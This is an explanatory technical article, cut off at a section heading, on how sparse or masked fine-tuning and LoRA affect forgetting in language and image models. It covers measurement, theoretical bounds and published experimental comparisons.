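# Forgetting, robustness and interference when fine-tuning changes few parameters

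## What is a sparse update, and how is forgetting measured?

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, most of them arranged in rectangular tables (matrices). Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them on an enormous, varied body of text until the model is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as worked mathematics problems or conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. The model gains a skill from fine-tuning but often loses some of what it learned in pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical exam questions may get better at those and worse at trivia. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is drastic.

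Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight at every step. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) showed that training can instead pick a small subset of the weights and update only those over many steps. The motivation was that a small update takes less room to store and requires less data to be sent between machines. If 99% of the weights keep exactly their pretrained values, the model may also keep most of its old abilities. This is a guess, and testing it requires carefully defining what it means to change few weights and what counts as forgetting.

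### The delta and the mask

Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and the result is the delta, which the literature also calls a task vector. It has one entry per weight. A mask is a table of the same size that holds only ones and zeros, and it marks which weights may change:

new weights = old weights + mask × delta

The mask multiplies the delta entry by entry. Suppose three old weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, the delta is 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, and the mask is 0, 0, 1. The new weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.08. An update's density is the share of weights it changes. An update is sparse if most weights keep exactly their old values, and dense if nearly all of them change, as in ordinary full fine-tuning.

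The mask can act during training or after it. At each step the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and strength of the adjustment that would reduce the error. The method in *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023) sets the gradients of all unselected weights to zero, so that only the selected ones move. Alternatively one can train densely and throw most of the delta away at the end. The two procedures generally give different models, because weights that train under a mask can adjust to the fact that their neighbours are frozen. (Zeroed gradients alone are also no guarantee of untouched weights: some optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into steps, shrink every weight slightly at each step whatever its gradient.)

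Sparse updates also differ in how the mask is chosen. In *Sparse High Rank Adapters*, Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024) trained 1–2% of a model's weights, selecting them by several rules, including at random, by largest absolute value, and by largest gradient on a small sample of data. Two updates with 1% density may therefore behave quite differently.

### Three counts that papers mix up

"Changes only 0.4% of the parameters" can mean at least three things: how many numbers the training algorithm adjusts, how many entries of the original matrix differ when training ends, or how many entries change in a single step. The distinction matters for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most popular parameter-efficient fine-tuning method.

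LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the standard formula:

delta = (α / r) × B × A

The rank r is the number of columns of B and rows of A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, LoRA trains r × (d_in + d_out) numbers instead of d_in × d_out.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of that. But each entry of the product B × A is a sum of eight terms, one for each column of B and its matching row of A, and such a sum is rarely exactly zero. Adding the product to the matrix therefore changes nearly all 16.8 million entries. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that LoRA weights fused into the pretrained ones "modify the entire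 weight tensor" (a tensor is a general term for such a table of numbers). A 0.1% mask on the same matrix trains about 16,800 numbers and changes at most that many entries, so LoRA trains about four times as many numbers as the mask but changes about a thousand times as many entries.

| Update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Numbers trained | Entries changed by the end | Entries changed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
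| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million | nearly all | nearly all |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | nearly all | nearly all |
| Fixed 0.1% mask | about 16,800 | at most 16,800 | at most 16,800 |
| 0.1% mask, chosen afresh each step | up to 16.8 million | from 16,800 to nearly all | at most 16,800 |

The case in the last row occurs in practice. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory-layer method that updates at most 1.38 million values in any one step but may update about 44 million over the whole run. Its LoRA baseline trains 9 million.

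Neither low rank nor sparsity implies the other. An update confined to the diagonal of the example matrix changes 4,096 entries, a density of 0.02%, and can still have the full rank of 4,096. A rank-8 LoRA update changes every entry but has rank of at most 8. Findings about LoRA are therefore evidence about training few parameters, but they cannot be assumed to hold for sparse updates.

Measuring sparsity requires a threshold for what counts as a changed weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines update sparsity as the share of weights that are the same before and after training. It treats two values as equal if they are within 0.00001 of each other, since a coarse number format can itself hide small changes. In one of the paper's runs, 72% of the weights never received an update, 20% ended up different,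 and 8% changed during training but the changes cancelled out. Comparing only the weights before and after training would count that 8% as untouched. The threshold matters for LoRA too. *Memorization* (2025) rebuilt the full delta of a rank-16 LoRA and found that only about 14% of the original weights grew by more than 1%. By the strict definition that update is dense, though most of its entries are tiny. Mukherjee and colleagues also caution that a sparse update does not produce a sparse model, because the model still uses the weights that were not updated.

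### Measuring what a model has lost

The usual measure of forgetting is a difference in test scores. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model Llama-2 on code and on mathematics, then averaged its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of other things: HellaSwag (pick the plausible continuation of an event), WinoGrande (work out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (grade-school science). Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the bookkeeping as two differences:

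learning delta = new-task accuracy after fine-tuning − new-task accuracy before

retaining delta = average old-task accuracy after fine-tuning − average old-task accuracy before

A negative retaining delta is forgetting. (These are differences between scores, and have nothing to do with the delta between weights.)

Other researchers measure prediction directly instead of using test questions. They average the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each word that actually comes next in a text. This average is the loss, and e raised to the loss is the perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words. Gupta and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of a small model on medical questions raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.1 to 18.9. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang,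 2026) tracks the loss on text of the kind used in pretraining. These measures detect damage too slight to change any test answer, but they give little idea of which ability has suffered.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) measures forgetting by scoring the fine-tuned model against the base model's predictions instead of the real next word. This score is closely related to KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of output probabilities differs from another. Under this measure, oddly, correcting one of the base model's mistakes counts as forgetting.

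Averages have a problem of their own. A model that scores 80% before and 80% after fine-tuning may have lost a tenth of the questions and gained a different tenth. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that recalling one fact does not make up for losing another, and so they count question by question. Forgetting is the share of items that were right before and wrong after. Guessing then gets in the way. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions by coin toss would appear to have a forgetting rate of 25% between them, with no knowledge involved. With k answer options, their correction subtracts the flips that luck would produce:

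chance flips = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The same reasoning limits how much a model can forget. By this estimate, a model that scores 40% on four-option questions can answer only 20% of them without guessing.

None of these measures shows that the weights have lost information. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that answered a question about a US president and then went on to write code, which made the answer hard for the scoring program to find. The fact may still be in the weights but harder to retrieve. The result is much the same for a user, but a researcher asking whether an update overwrote something should distinguish lost information from information that is harder to retrieve.

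Readers can also misjudge the size of forgetting if they see only the drop in percentage points or only the relative drop. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 0.256 to 0.163, which is a drop of 9.3 points, or 36% in relative terms. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) reports relative drops of 89% for full fine-tuning and 11% for its sparse method on NaturalQuestions, a question-answering test. Its appendix suggests that the ordinary model started near 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 89% drop would be a fall of about 12 points, to almost zero.

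### Unfamiliar data, safety and interference

Three properties related to forgetting need their own measurements. One is accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which measures how well the model handles inputs that differ systematically from the fine-tuning examples, as when a classifier fine-tuned on photographs has to label drawings of the same objects. In the cleanest version, the task stays the same and only the inputs change, whereas forgetting concerns other tasks. Papers also use the term more loosely. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses "out-of-distribution" for abilities of the base model that instruction data would not be expected to improve, which comes close to measuring forgetting.

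Safety behaviour mainly means declining harmful requests, and it is usually measured by the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model turns down. Refusals of harmless prompts also need to be measured, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Joshi and colleagues include refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) among nine categories of old ability, and average all nine. This average can hide a large drop in one category. If the refusal rate fell by 27 points and the other eight categories held steady, the average would fall by only 3.

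Interference is the harm that an update for one task does to another task. To measure it in sequential training, researchers train a model on task 1, then on task 2, and test it on task 1 again. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry questions and then on the use of software tools. With one choice of settings, the model scored well on tool use, at 64.26%, but had lost most of what it had learned about chemistry. Interference is also measured in merging, which adds together the deltas of separately fine-tuned models. For each task, the measure is how far the merged model falls short of the model fine-tuned for that task alone.

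### Why the comparison has to be at equal learning

A frozen model forgets nothing, and Biderman and colleagues remark that it is trivial that models which change less in fine-tuning forget less. The important question is whether one method forgets less than another for the same gain.

Forgetting is hard to compare between methods that have learned different amounts. Suppose method A raises the new-task score by 10 points and lowers the old scores by 8, while method B raises the new score by 2 and lowers the old ones by 1. B forgets less, both in total and per point gained (0.5 against 0.8). A scores higher, +2 to +1, on the main criterion of Joshi and colleagues, which adds gain and loss together. But the two models stopped at different gains. A might have lost 3 points or none when it had gained 2, and B might have lost 5 or 20 if it had been trained until it gained 10.

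One remedy is to train every model to the same level on the new task and then compare how much each has forgotten. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) does this with small models that learn English first and are then fine-tuned until they reach a set loss on Spanish. Another is to plot the whole trade-off between learning and forgetting. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of models per method under different settings, plotted new-task against old-task scores, and kept each method's frontier, the models that no other run of that method beats on both scores. If a user can say how much forgetting is tolerable, comparing each method's best new-task gain within that limit is enough.

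The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, is usually the setting that matters most. For each method, Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best results on the new task. After instruction training on code, full fine-tuning scored 0.414 on the old tests and a rank-64 LoRA scored 0.509, and the view that LoRA forgets less became widely accepted. Their trade-off curves were more mixed, however, and on mathematics tended to favour full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment on the same model but kept the runs at every learning rate. With the optimizer used in pretraining, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. In their smaller experiments, for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model forgot less and learned at least as much, and higher LoRA ranks generally did better than lower ones.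 When they kept only the learning rate that gave the best results on the new task, LoRA again appeared to forget less.

Studies still disagree about how much gentler settings reduce learning of the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same new-task score, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues found settings on the tool-use task that lowered new-task accuracy by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities. The test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point loss is one question.

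Learning rate doesn't explain every gap in forgetting, either. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, and measured retention as the percentage of its original accuracy on other image sets that it kept after fine-tuning. When CLIP was trained on satellite photographs, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy on the new task with 41.2% retention, while LoRA reached 95.2% with 86.4% retention. Across the four learning rates tried, retention under full fine-tuning ranged from 3.7% to 55.0%, so even the highest value was far below LoRA's 86.4%.

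## Why would changing fewer weights protect what a model already knows?

How well a sparse update protects an old task depends on how sensitive that task is to the weights that change, and on how far they change. The simplest argument for sparse updates is that unchanged weights retain whatever they stored before. But an ability is spread across many weights. An answer about history may depend on millions of them, and changing a few can make it wrong even if all the others stay frozen.

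### How the old loss responds to a delta

For small changes, a standard approximation (a second-order Taylor expansion) makes this precise. Let δ be the delta, g the gradient of the old task's loss at the pretrained weights, and H a table of curvatures with one row and one column per weight. Then

rise in old loss ≈ g · δ + ½ × δ · Hδ

The first term multiplies each weight's change by the slope of the old loss in that weight, and adds up the results. If the pretrained weights were at a minimum of the old loss, every slope would be zero, and so would the term. Pretraining moves the weights towards such a point, but developers usually stop before reaching it. The loss on a particular ability, such as trivia, can also have a slope even where the average loss over all pretraining text is flat. The term can also be negative, in which case fine-tuning improves performance on the old task.

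The second term accounts for the curvature of the old loss. Each diagonal entry of H is the curvature along one weight, and changing that weight alone contributes half this curvature times the square of the change. Each off-diagonal entry is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. Halving every change halves the first term and quarters the second, so small steps protect old abilities whatever fraction of the weights they change.

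A mask sets most entries of δ to zero, which removes their contributions from both terms. If k weights change, k slopes and k × k curvature entries remain, but nothing in the formula makes them small.

### Equal length, unequal damage

An update to one weight can raise the old loss as much as an update of the same length spread over 100 weights, where length is the square root of the sum of squared changes. This example assumes for now that the slopes of the old loss are zero, the weights do not interact, and every weight has curvature 1. Moving 100 weights by 0.1 each and moving a single weight by 1 are both updates of length 1. The first raises the old loss by 100 × ½ × 0.1² = 0.5, and the second by ½ × 1² = 0.5.

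If the single weight has curvature 0.01, the rise is only 0.005. If it has curvature 50, the rise is 25. The choice of weight changes the result by a factor of 5,000 while density and length stay fixed. (Some weights do have outsized influence: researchers have found single weights in language models whose removal raises prediction error by orders of magnitude.)

Two updates of equal length can teach the model different amounts, though, so it is fairer to compare updates that achieve equal learning. Suppose that in each of the 100 weights, the new task's loss has a slope of 1 and the old task's loss has a curvature of 1. To lower the new loss by 1, the dense update moves every weight by 0.01, which raises the old loss by 100 × ½ × 0.01² = 0.005. The sparse update has to move its one weight by 1, which raises the old loss by 0.5, a hundred times as much. The sparse update would do no more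 harm than the dense one if its weight had an old-task curvature of 0.01, or if the new task's slope in that weight were 10.

The general formula follows from the same assumptions. Let s be the new task's slope in a weight, h the old task's curvature there, and G the required fall in the new loss. The least possible damage is then

smallest rise in old loss = G² / (2 × sum of s²/h)

where the sum runs over the weights that may change. Taking weights out of the sum can only increase the damage. A random 1% mask keeps about 1% of the sum, so it makes the least possible damage about a hundred times larger. In this approximation no sparse update can beat the best dense one.

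Ordinary fine-tuning, however, does not find the best dense update. It follows the new task's gradient and ignores the old task's curvature, so it also moves weights that matter a lot to the old task and hardly at all to the new one. A mask that excludes those weights can reduce forgetting, so sparsity can still help, but the benefit depends on which weights are chosen.

Interactions between weights complicate the comparison. Suppose every entry of H equals 1, so that the interaction between any two weights is as strong as each weight's own curvature. The old loss then rises by half the square of the sum of the changes. The dense update changes 100 weights by 0.01 each, and its changes sum to 1, as do those of the sparse update. Both therefore raise the old loss by 0.5, and the dense update loses its advantage. If half of the dense changes were positive and half negative, they would cancel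 and leave the old loss unchanged, though with these slopes the model would learn nothing new either. A sparse update changes fewer pairs of weights, so there are fewer chances for damage to add up or cancel out.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use nearly the same expansion to choose a mask, but apply it to the new task's loss. They show that, ignoring interactions between weights, the best change to one weight lowers that loss by s²/2h, where h is now the new task's curvature, so the best mask takes the weights with the largest s²/h. Curvatures take a lot of computation, so in practice they replace them all with a single constant and pick the weights with the largest squared gradients. This is a sensible way to find weights that learn quickly, but it uses no information about the old task and could well select weights that the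 old task depends on.

Masking reduces learning less when the new task's gradient is concentrated in a few weights. Song, Li and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning gradients as quasi-sparse, with a small share of entries much larger than the rest. Training only the weights with those entries therefore keeps most of the useful gradient, but it doesn't follow that the old task has low curvature there. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) argue for changing the smallest weights instead, because they think the large ones probably encode the important features from pretraining. Their theorem is about a small two-layer network and defines the old representation as preserved if the largest neurons stay fixed, so the preservation half of the result is true by definition.

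### A bound for a single training step

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, connect forgetting directly to the number of weights that change. They consider one step of plain gradient descent on a new task, which moves the weights by −η times the new task's gradient, where η is the step size. By the mean value theorem,

rise in old loss = −η × (old gradient · new gradient)

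with the old gradient taken at some point along the step. This is exact. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step helps both tasks. If they are at right angles, the old loss does not change (to first order), and if they point in opposing directions it rises.

Suppose that the new gradient has k non-zero entries and length at most B, and that no entry of the old gradient is larger than b in absolute value anywhere within reach of the step. Two standard inequalities then give a bound. By Hölder's inequality, the product of the two gradients is at most b times the sum of the absolute entries of the new gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √k times the gradient's length. Together,

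rise in old loss ≤ η × b × B × √k

The paper prints this result as η × b × k, without B, which cannot be right in general. Take a single weight in which the old loss has slope −1 and the new loss has slope 10. The step moves the weight down by 10η, and the old loss rises by 10η. The printed bound allows a rise of only η, while the bound with B gives exactly 10η. (The printed form does hold for an optimizer that moves each selected weight by at most η per step. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, comes close to this, because it rescales every weight's gradient.)

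If everything else stays the same, going from all weights to 1% of them cuts √k, and hence the bound, by a factor of ten. In practice everything else does not stay the same. A mask on the largest gradient entries may keep most of B. People who train few weights also tend to use a larger η: Zhou and colleagues set the learning rate on their first image task to 0.001 for their sparse optimizer and 0.0001 for AdamW, the standard dense one, and a tenfold increase would cancel a tenfold fall in √k. (Their sparse runs still ended up closer to the pretrained weights, at a distance of 0.68 against 0.83.)

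An upper bound also cannot show which of two updates does more harm, since the one with the higher bound may do less. Suppose a model has two weights, the old loss has slope 1 in both, and the new loss has slopes 1 and −1. A dense step moves the first weight down by η and the second up by η, so the old loss does not change. If the first weight is frozen, the second still moves up by η, and the old loss rises by η. The sparse step causes more forgetting, despite its smaller k and shorter gradient, because the mask removed the change that offset the other.

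Mirzadeh and colleagues tested network width, the number of units per layer, rather than sparse updates. They trained small image classifiers of different widths on several tasks in turn. On handwritten digits rotated by a different angle for each task, average forgetting fell from 36.9 points at width 32 to 26.7 points at width 2,048, and the wider networks learned each task slightly better. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, making the network eight times wider cut forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points.

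The wider networks had sparser gradients, meaning that more entries were close to zero. Their gradients for different tasks were also closer to orthogonal, and their weights moved a shorter relative distance. The experiment can't separate these three explanations. The bound also counts entries that are exactly zero, whereas the experiment measured entries that are close to zero.

Deeper networks, by contrast, forgot more. At width 128, an eight-layer network forgot 35.4 points and a two-layer network 31.5. This was probably because the deeper network had larger gradients. On the fifth digit task, the gradient in the first layer was almost three times as large in an eight-layer network as in a two-layer one.

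For a whole training run, the same paper gives a bound that doesn't depend directly on k. If the weights end up a distance D from their starting point, the old loss rises by at most D times the greatest length of its gradient within that distance. Sparsity affects the bound only through D. If no weight changes by more than c, then D is at most c × √k, so changing fewer weights keeps D smaller as long as those weights don't move further to compensate. A dense update with tiny changes can keep D just as small.

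### Sparsity as a regularizer

Another line of theory treats the mask as a form of regularization, meaning anything that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A common form adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from the pretrained weights. A mask is stricter with the frozen weights, which it doesn't let change at all, but it puts no penalty on changes to the others.

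Fu and colleagues turn the mask into an ordinary penalty. First they replace the ban on moving frozen weights with a penalty equal to the squared distance those weights move. Then they average over random masks of density p. Each weight is frozen with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty is (1 − p) times the squared length of the whole delta. This penalty pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value, with strength 0.99 at 1% density and zero at full density.

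The penalty makes training more stable, in a technical sense: removing one of the n training examples and training again changes the loss on that example only a little. Their theorem bounds the average change by

2ρ² / ((Λ + 2(1 − p)) × n)

Here ρ is the fastest rate at which the loss on one example can change as the weights move, and Λ is the smallest curvature of the new task's loss at the solution. A lower density p makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. A second theorem uses this stability to bound the error on unseen examples by the training error plus a term that shrinks as p falls. But training error may rise if too few weights are free to fit the data, so the authors expect lower density to help up to a point and then hurt. When they lowered density from 2% to 0.02%, performance dropped sharply below some threshold.

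The proof assumes that the curvature at the solution is not negative in any direction and that removing an example leads to a nearby solution. These assumptions are common but hard to check for a large network. The averaging over masks is a bigger concern. The theorem describes a model in which every weight is pulled mildly, whereas in a real sparse update some weights are fixed and the rest are not pulled at all. It also assumes that the mask is independent of the data, while many methods use the data to choose the mask. Fu and colleagues point out that such choices can be fragile. If two weights have scores of 0.99 and 1 and only one can be selected, a slight change in the data may swap them. With one method that revised its mask every 600 steps, they found that the training error jumped back to nearly its initial value at each revision.

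The bound also barely differs between the densities people use. If Λ is close to zero, which is plausible for a network with many nearly flat directions, lowering the density from 50% to 1% roughly halves the bound, but lowering it from 1% to 0.1% reduces the bound by less than 1%. The theory also counts LoRA as sparse, by treating its added matrices as part of a larger network in which everything else is frozen, although LoRA's merged update is dense.

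Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorems concern generalization on the new task, not forgetting of the old one. The n examples and the "fresh examples" both come from the new task, and ρ and Λ describe the new task's loss. An update to only the single weight with an old-task curvature of 50 could be perfectly stable on the new task and still raise the old loss by 25. Song and colleagues use another kind of bound, known as PAC-Bayesian, in which pretraining supplies a better starting guess about where good weights lie, but it also bounds generalization error on the task being learned.

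The penalty is somewhat relevant to forgetting, because it keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values, which limits how much the old loss can rise. But the stability theorem bounds the difference between two fine-tuned models, one trained with a particular example and one without it. These models could be close to each other even if both had moved far from the pretrained model and forgotten the same things.

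### How far the remaining weights have to move

In *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) include the old task in their theoretical analysis of linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of random inputs. They split the model's weights into a shared part and a task-specific part. After learning one task, the model learns a second in one of two ways. "Frozen training" keeps the shared weights fixed and adjusts only the task-specific ones. "Initialized training", which corresponds to full fine-tuning, starts from the old weights and adjusts all of them. In the main case, each method makes the smallest change that fits the new examples exactly.

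Forgetting here means the increase in squared distance from the correct weights for the first task. This measure counts every weight equally, as if the loss had the same curvature along each one, which isolates the effect of how far the weights move.

Freezing the shared weights protects them from change, but the remaining weights must then fit everything in the new data that the frozen ones get wrong, including random noise. With n new examples and m trainable weights, this noise contributes to forgetting in proportion to n / (m − n − 1). For 100 examples, that factor is 0.01 with 10,000 trainable weights, 0.11 with 1,000, and 11 with 110. When the trainable weights barely outnumber the examples, they must change a lot to fit every example.

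The best number of trainable weights balances these effects. In the formula of He and colleagues, the part of forgetting that depends on m is

n × (C / (m − n − 1) − S / m)

S is large when the two tasks need similar task-specific weights. C is large when the new data are noisy or the frozen weights are wrong for the new task. Treating both as constants, forgetting is lowest at

m = (n + 1) × (S + √(S × C)) / (S − C)

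provided that S is greater than C and C is greater than zero. With 100 examples, S = 4 and C = 1, the best m is 202. The expression above then equals about −1.0, compared with 7.5 at m = 110 and −0.3 at m = 1,000. (A negative value means that learning the second task reduces error on the first, which can happen when the tasks are similar.) If C is as large as S or larger, there is no such optimum, and forgetting keeps falling as more weights become trainable.

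Density does not directly affect this result. With S and C held fixed, 202 trainable weights are about 2% of a model with 10,000 weights and 0.02% of a model with a million. The optimum depends on the amount and quality of the new data and on how similar the tasks are. Another theorem gives the condition under which frozen training forgets less than initialized training, and this condition also favours freezing when the tasks are similar and the noise is low.

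The same paper reports experiments on small image classifiers, and the direction of the results roughly fits the theory. On CIFAR-100 split into a sequence of tasks, forgetting was 23.96 points with frozen training and 24.84 with initialized training. When the researchers made the tasks more alike by having them share classes, freezing's advantage grew from 0.88 to 1.61 points. On bird photographs, the two methods were almost level, at 21.18 and 21.28 points. After the researchers corrupted images to make the tasks less alike, forgetting was slightly higher with frozen training, at 23.96 points against 23.21.

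Most of these gaps are small, and each result averages only three runs. The comparison is also uneven because the frozen models had learned less. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 sequence, their accuracy on each task just after training on it was 57.37%, compared with 60.72% for initialized training.

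## Do masked updates to ordinary weights forget less than full fine-tuning?

In most published comparisons, a model trained with masked updates keeps more of its old abilities than a fully fine-tuned one, often by a wide margin. But the margin depends more on which weights can change than on how many. Some of the fully fine-tuned models also learned so poorly that they are weak baselines.

### Four head-to-head tests

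Most of the models below are transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

Zhang, Janson and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update*, fine-tuned CLIP on six image datasets, including aircraft, cars and traffic signs. They split each dataset into ten groups of classes and trained on the groups in turn. For each group, they trained only the 10% of weights in each block's first feed-forward layer that had the largest gradients on the new images, or about 3% of the whole model. To measure forgetting, they tested how well the model still recognised the everyday objects in ImageNet, a large photo collection. Both the masked model and the dense baseline were also trained on stored examples from earlier groups.

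In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2, an English-speaking assistant, on plain text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Such training can make a model a worse assistant. Their method first runs 500 samples of the original instruction data through the model. It scores each weight by its absolute value times the magnitude of the input it multiplies, adds up the scores in each matrix column, and freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals. The embedding and output layers stay trainable, so slightly more than half of the weights can change, which is not strictly a sparse update.

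Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a tenth of a chat dataset. Their pipeline, P2D, does a trial run of 20 steps on 100 examples to find the 10% of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) whose weights change most. It then trains only those heads, which hold about 1% of the model's weights.

NanoAdam, an optimizer by Zhou and colleagues, updates the weights with the smallest absolute values and periodically reselects them. Depending on the density chosen, it leaves over 80% of the large weights unchanged. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then on photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, and tested them on CIFAR-10 again.

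| Model and old-task test | Weights trained | New-task result, full / masked | Old score before | After full | After masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet accuracy | 3% | +18.5 / +21.3 points | 63.6 | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, following instructions | just over half | +10.6 / +10.9 in translation score | 67.5 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU exam questions | about 1% | not reported with these scores | 74.2 | 56.3 | 67.5 |
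| ResNet101, CIFAR-10 accuracy | the smallest | 53.0% / 81.5% accuracy | 97.7 / 96.3 | 29.6 | 83.8 |

Masking did not always prevent serious losses. On ARC-Challenge, P2D's model fell from 88.1 to 78.2 with about 99% of its weights frozen, compared with a fall to 61.9 under full fine-tuning. ResNet101 lost 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 even with NanoAdam.

Some of OLMo's measured forgetting came from mixing languages. Models trained with randomly chosen matrices frozen mixed languages in 6.4% of their answers, against 1.0% for models trained with the method of Yamaguchi and colleagues. When asked in English how to look after a wooden table, one of the models with randomly frozen matrices answered in a jumble of English and Igbo. But language mixing can't explain all of the forgetting, because the 7-billion-weight model also lost half of its score on a programming test after full fine-tuning, while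 the masked model lost a tenth.

### How good were the dense baselines?

In the three tests with a new-task score, the masked model learned at least as much as the dense one, so it did not keep its old abilities merely by learning less. The two models' new-task results were closest for OLMo. Besides the translation scores in the table, its accuracy on reading comprehension in the new languages was 40.3% with the mask and 39.3% without.

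Still, a dense run with better settings might have forgotten less. Yamaguchi and colleagues write that they did not search exhaustively for the best settings for any method. ResNet101 reached only 53% on the flowers under AdamW, so something was wrong with that run besides forgetting. With ViT-Large, a larger image model, AdamW reached 92.5% on the flowers and forgot just 0.69 points of CIFAR-10. NanoAdam did better on both, reaching 98.1% and forgetting 0.02 points, but AdamW had left little forgetting to prevent.

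The Qwen comparison is the hardest to interpret. A 26-point fall on ARC-Challenge after training on a modest amount of ordinary chat data may be a sign of harsh training settings, and the forgetting results don't include a measure of how well the models learned the chat data. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on a full mathematics dataset, training only P2D's heads reached 83.0% and full fine-tuning reached 81.6%. So training only those heads need not limit learning, but the two chat models may still have learned different amounts.

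The amount of training also affects forgetting. When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Igbo experiment with 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 200 million, full fine-tuning lowered the instruction-following score only from 67.5 to 64.5. It still lowered the mathematics score from 79.6 to 68.5, while the masked model scored 78.3. The fully fine-tuned model was slightly better than the masked model at translating into Igbo (30.9 against 28.9) and slightly worse at reading it. Overtraining therefore accounts for some of the advantage of masking, but apparently not all of it.

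### Random masks

A random mask is the best control for testing whether a careful choice of weights matters, because it changes equally many weights without using any information about them. On OLMo, full fine-tuning lowered four scores for chat, instruction following and mathematics by an average of 34.1% relative to the original model. Freezing a random half of the columns reduced the loss to 18.2%. Learning hardly changed, with translation scores of 30.7 for full fine-tuning and 30.2 for the random mask, and reading comprehension scores of 39.3% and 39.4%. On the 13-billion-weight model, the loss was 32.3% with full fine-tuning and 16.0% with the random mask. A rival method that freezes randomly chosen matrices had a loss of 18.0% on the smaller model.

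Freezing weights at random roughly halved forgetting, with almost no reduction in learning. This is about what the formula for small changes predicts. If weights don't interact and the old loss is flat at the starting weights, freezing a random half while the rest move as far as before removes about half of the damage, though test scores may not track the loss this closely. But by the same formula, scaling every change in a dense update to 0.7 of its size would also halve the damage. Without dense runs at smaller learning rates, we can't tell whether forgetting fell because the update was sparse or because the weights moved less in total.

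When a random 10% of the weights in CLIP's first feed-forward layers were trainable, the model gained 17.7 points on the new tasks and lost 0.04 on ImageNet. The dense baseline gained 18.5 and lost 17.6. Some of the random mask's benefit, however, may come from leaving the other layers unchanged. Location did make some difference when Zhang and colleagues selected weights by gradient. Training a tenth of the attention weights lowered the ImageNet score by 0.3 points, while training a tenth of the second feed-forward layers lowered it by 1.9, with similar gains on the new tasks.

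Chen and colleagues also tried random attention heads, but compared them only on new tasks. With all the mathematics data, training random heads raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 62.3% to 68.1%, compared with 83.0% for selected heads. A test of forgetting with random heads would have to account for how little they learn.

### Choosing weights by the new task or by the old one

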